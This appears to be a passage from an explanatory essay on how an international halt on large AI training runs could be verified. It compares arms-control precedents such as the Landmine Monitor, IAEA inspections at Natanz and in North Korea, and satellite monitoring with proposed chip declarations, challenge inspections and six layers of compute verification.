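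The Monitor mostly collects public information. More than a dozen researchers cover over 30 countries, with help from local campaigners. The treaty requires states to file transparency reports, and the Monitor adds information from other sources. From January to October, its editors update the country profiles and draft the annual report. A committee that includes five NGOs then reviews the text, and governments can send corrections. The Monitor also revises its figures. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data* (2026) covers 40 countries for 2025 and warns that the numbers will change as more reports arrive.

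Nine governments and the Holy See helped pay for the 2025 edition. The United States, which has not joined the treaty, restricted its money to subjects such as casualties and mine clearance. A group that judges governments while taking their money has a conflict of interest, though having ten donors makes it harder for any one of them to suppress a finding.

This system suits landmines because they injure people and can stay in the ground for decades. It is less suited to secret stockpiles, and the Monitor does not send researchers into war zones. The system also cannot make a state obey. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) describes Ukraine's use of antipersonnel mines, and its attempt in July 2025 to suspend its obligations, as grave breaches. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty, which still has 162 members,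 according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). The governments announced the withdrawals and the attempted suspension themselves, so no investigation was needed to uncover them.

### Natanz and North Korea

Under nuclear safeguards, states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declarations. But inspectors who spend most of their time at declared sites may not know where else to look.

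In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility near Natanz. The group had a political motive and kept making such claims. Baragona (2003) reports that in February 2003 it pointed to another site, supposedly registered as a watch factory. The IAEA didn't have to take the group's word because it had an agreement with Iran and could ask Iran about the claims.

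According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the agency's head asked Iran's vice president in September 2002 whether the reports were true. They agreed on a visit in October, which was later delayed until February 2003. In the meantime the US government publicly confirmed that the site existed, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. When the agency's head arrived at Natanz, the IAEA report says, Iran had already installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in a pilot plant. Iran declared the plant to the agency during the visit.

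The failures that the IAEA listed in June 2003 concerned 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds that Iran had imported in 1991 and never reported, along with what it had done with them. The supplier country had confirmed the shipment only recently, after repeated questions from the agency. Building Natanz, the site the exiles had drawn attention to, was not on the list. Under the arrangement in force until that February, Iran had to describe a new facility only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. So the exiles' tip led to access and further questions, but the proof of a breach came largely from records of a different activity.

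Even then, Iran limited the inspectors' access. The IAEA wanted to take samples at a workshop in Tehran where Iran had made centrifuge parts. Iran at first refused, saying that only an additional agreement would require it to allow this. It let inspectors see part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, but it had still not allowed sampling when the report came out.

A finding came ten months after the exiles' announcement, but the case took much longer to reach the Security Council. The IAEA's board sent it there on 4 February 2006, according to a letter forwarded by Annan (2006), then the UN secretary-general.

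In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea because of intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could not get in, but the refusal gave its board something definite to report to the Security Council that April.

### When a government's own spies check a treaty

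Member states supplied the intelligence about North Korea. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. Much of this intelligence comes from what arms control treaties call "national technical means", which covers a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing.

The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defences made some spying a formal part of arms control. Each side agreed to use its own technical means, such as satellites, to check on the other, and not to interfere with the other's. Later agreements contain similar language, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and New START of 2010. These clauses give no special status to satellite pictures used by a university laboratory or an NGO.

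Countries without large intelligence services have to rely on others. Baker and colleagues suggest that under an AI agreement between the United States and China, a smaller state might trust each of them to watch the other, because each would want to know whether the other was complying. This is a plausible way to detect a breach but a less plausible way to prove one, because a government may refuse to reveal how it knows about the breach. The smaller state would then have to decide whether to believe it.

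### The draft agreement for an AI halt

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to connect outside evidence to inspections. A coalition led by the United States and China would create a technical body to monitor chips and collect information. One division of that body would receive declarations, intelligence from member states and reports from individuals. The draft would also bar members from interfering with each other's national technical means or deliberately hiding activities from them.

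It also protects informants more than nuclear safeguards do. An employer could not enforce a confidentiality contract against someone who reported a breach, and retaliation would violate the agreement. Scher and colleagues say the nuclear rules do not protect informants from their own governments.

Suppose an engineer reports a hidden cluster of chips to the technical body. Another member state could raise the concern with the government responsible, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the other state could ask the Executive Council for a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Council could also propose one based on its own analysts' work. Once the Council approved, the government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and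 search any vehicle leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

These deadlines would require much faster action than the IAEA managed at Natanz. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. If that consensus has to include the suspected country, either could veto an inspection on its own territory, and the procedure would work least well against the two countries that matter most.

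The inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand an inspection and gives the accused state no right to refuse. Scher points out that no state has ever demanded one. A government may hesitate because it fears retaliation, or because an inspection that found nothing would make its intelligence services look foolish. The same worries could put states off demanding inspections under an AI agreement, whatever deadlines it set.

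### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues approach the problem from the technical side. They divide it into checking that declared AI work is what its owner says it is, and checking that nobody is doing undeclared work. They then propose six largely independent ways of doing both, so that a cheater who defeated one would still have to get past the others:

| Layer | How it could reveal a breach | Main difficulty |
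|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Measurements show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs secure computers that both sides trust |
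| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report what they know | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Employees' answers conflict | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

The technical methods could eventually give precise answers, but most are not ready. Satellite pictures and open sources could help inspectors decide where to go, though they are not among the six methods.

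Their proposal also covers what to do when the evidence is unclear. The verifier would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts. It could then examine a particular site or group of employees more closely and, if doubts remained, ask to see more sensitive information. In an emergency, it might demand that the suspect switch off some of its chips during the investigation. That would be expensive, so a false alarm could do serious damage.

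They also suggest that an agreement could count refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. A verifier who could not prove what was happening inside a building might still prove that the owner had kept inspectors out. North Korea's refusal had much the same effect in 1993.

### Could outside evidence carry a halt at first?

A full inspection system for a training halt might take years to build. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the verification methods they examined need years of research, but they note that whistleblower programmes and interviews have strong precedents. The American-Soviet nuclear agreements of 1972 are also encouraging, because they had no on-site inspections and relied on each side's satellites and listening posts. However, missile silos were easier to count from space than training runs would be.

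States can also begin with rules they can check using the evidence they have. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues describe a similar option for AI chips. In the first ten days, governments could declare and centralise the chips held at sites with more than 100,000 of them. Over the next thirty days, they could do the same for sites with more than 10,000. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000 chips without the owner's help. A company planning a very large forbidden run would then risk detection by satellites, rival spies and its own staff before inspections began.

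The opposing argument is that an AI training halt would mainly produce accusations that nobody could settle. A country that wanted to resume training would gain by accusing its rival of cheating, whether or not the rival had cheated. An innocent government could not show that it had no secret training run without opening its most sensitive laboratories, possibly to the accuser. A guilty government could destroy the evidence, since a developer could delete the logs of a training run in an afternoon. By contrast, Meselson's team could still reconstruct the Sverdlovsk outbreak 13 years later because graves, witnesses and weather records remained.

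An unsettled accusation could also be more dangerous under a halt than it was in the Sverdlovsk case. The draft agreement would let a member take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, on "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence. These actions are meant as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues hope that states would wait for a ruling if deadlines were short. But in an emergency a government could act on its own reading of the evidence. If American intelligence made a mistake like the one over yellow rain, it could lead to an attack on a data centre whose operators had broken no rule.

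The record of older arms treaties suggests that outside evidence is not enough to establish a breach when nobody has a right of access. In Sverdlovsk, good intelligence and a capable independent scientist could not settle the main question until the government changed. At Natanz, a claim from a partisan source led to a documented finding within a year because Iran had already accepted inspectors and would have faced consequences for turning them away.

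A halt could get that benefit without waiting for advanced technology. Scher and Thiergart say that the data centre inspections they propose could start immediately if governments let inspectors in. If an agreement allowed even a few such visits from its first day, inspectors could use them to check outsiders' evidence. They could quickly test a claim that a building contained undeclared chips. A claim that declared chips had done forbidden work the month before would be harder to test, because inspectors would need a way to tell whether anyone had altered the operator's records.
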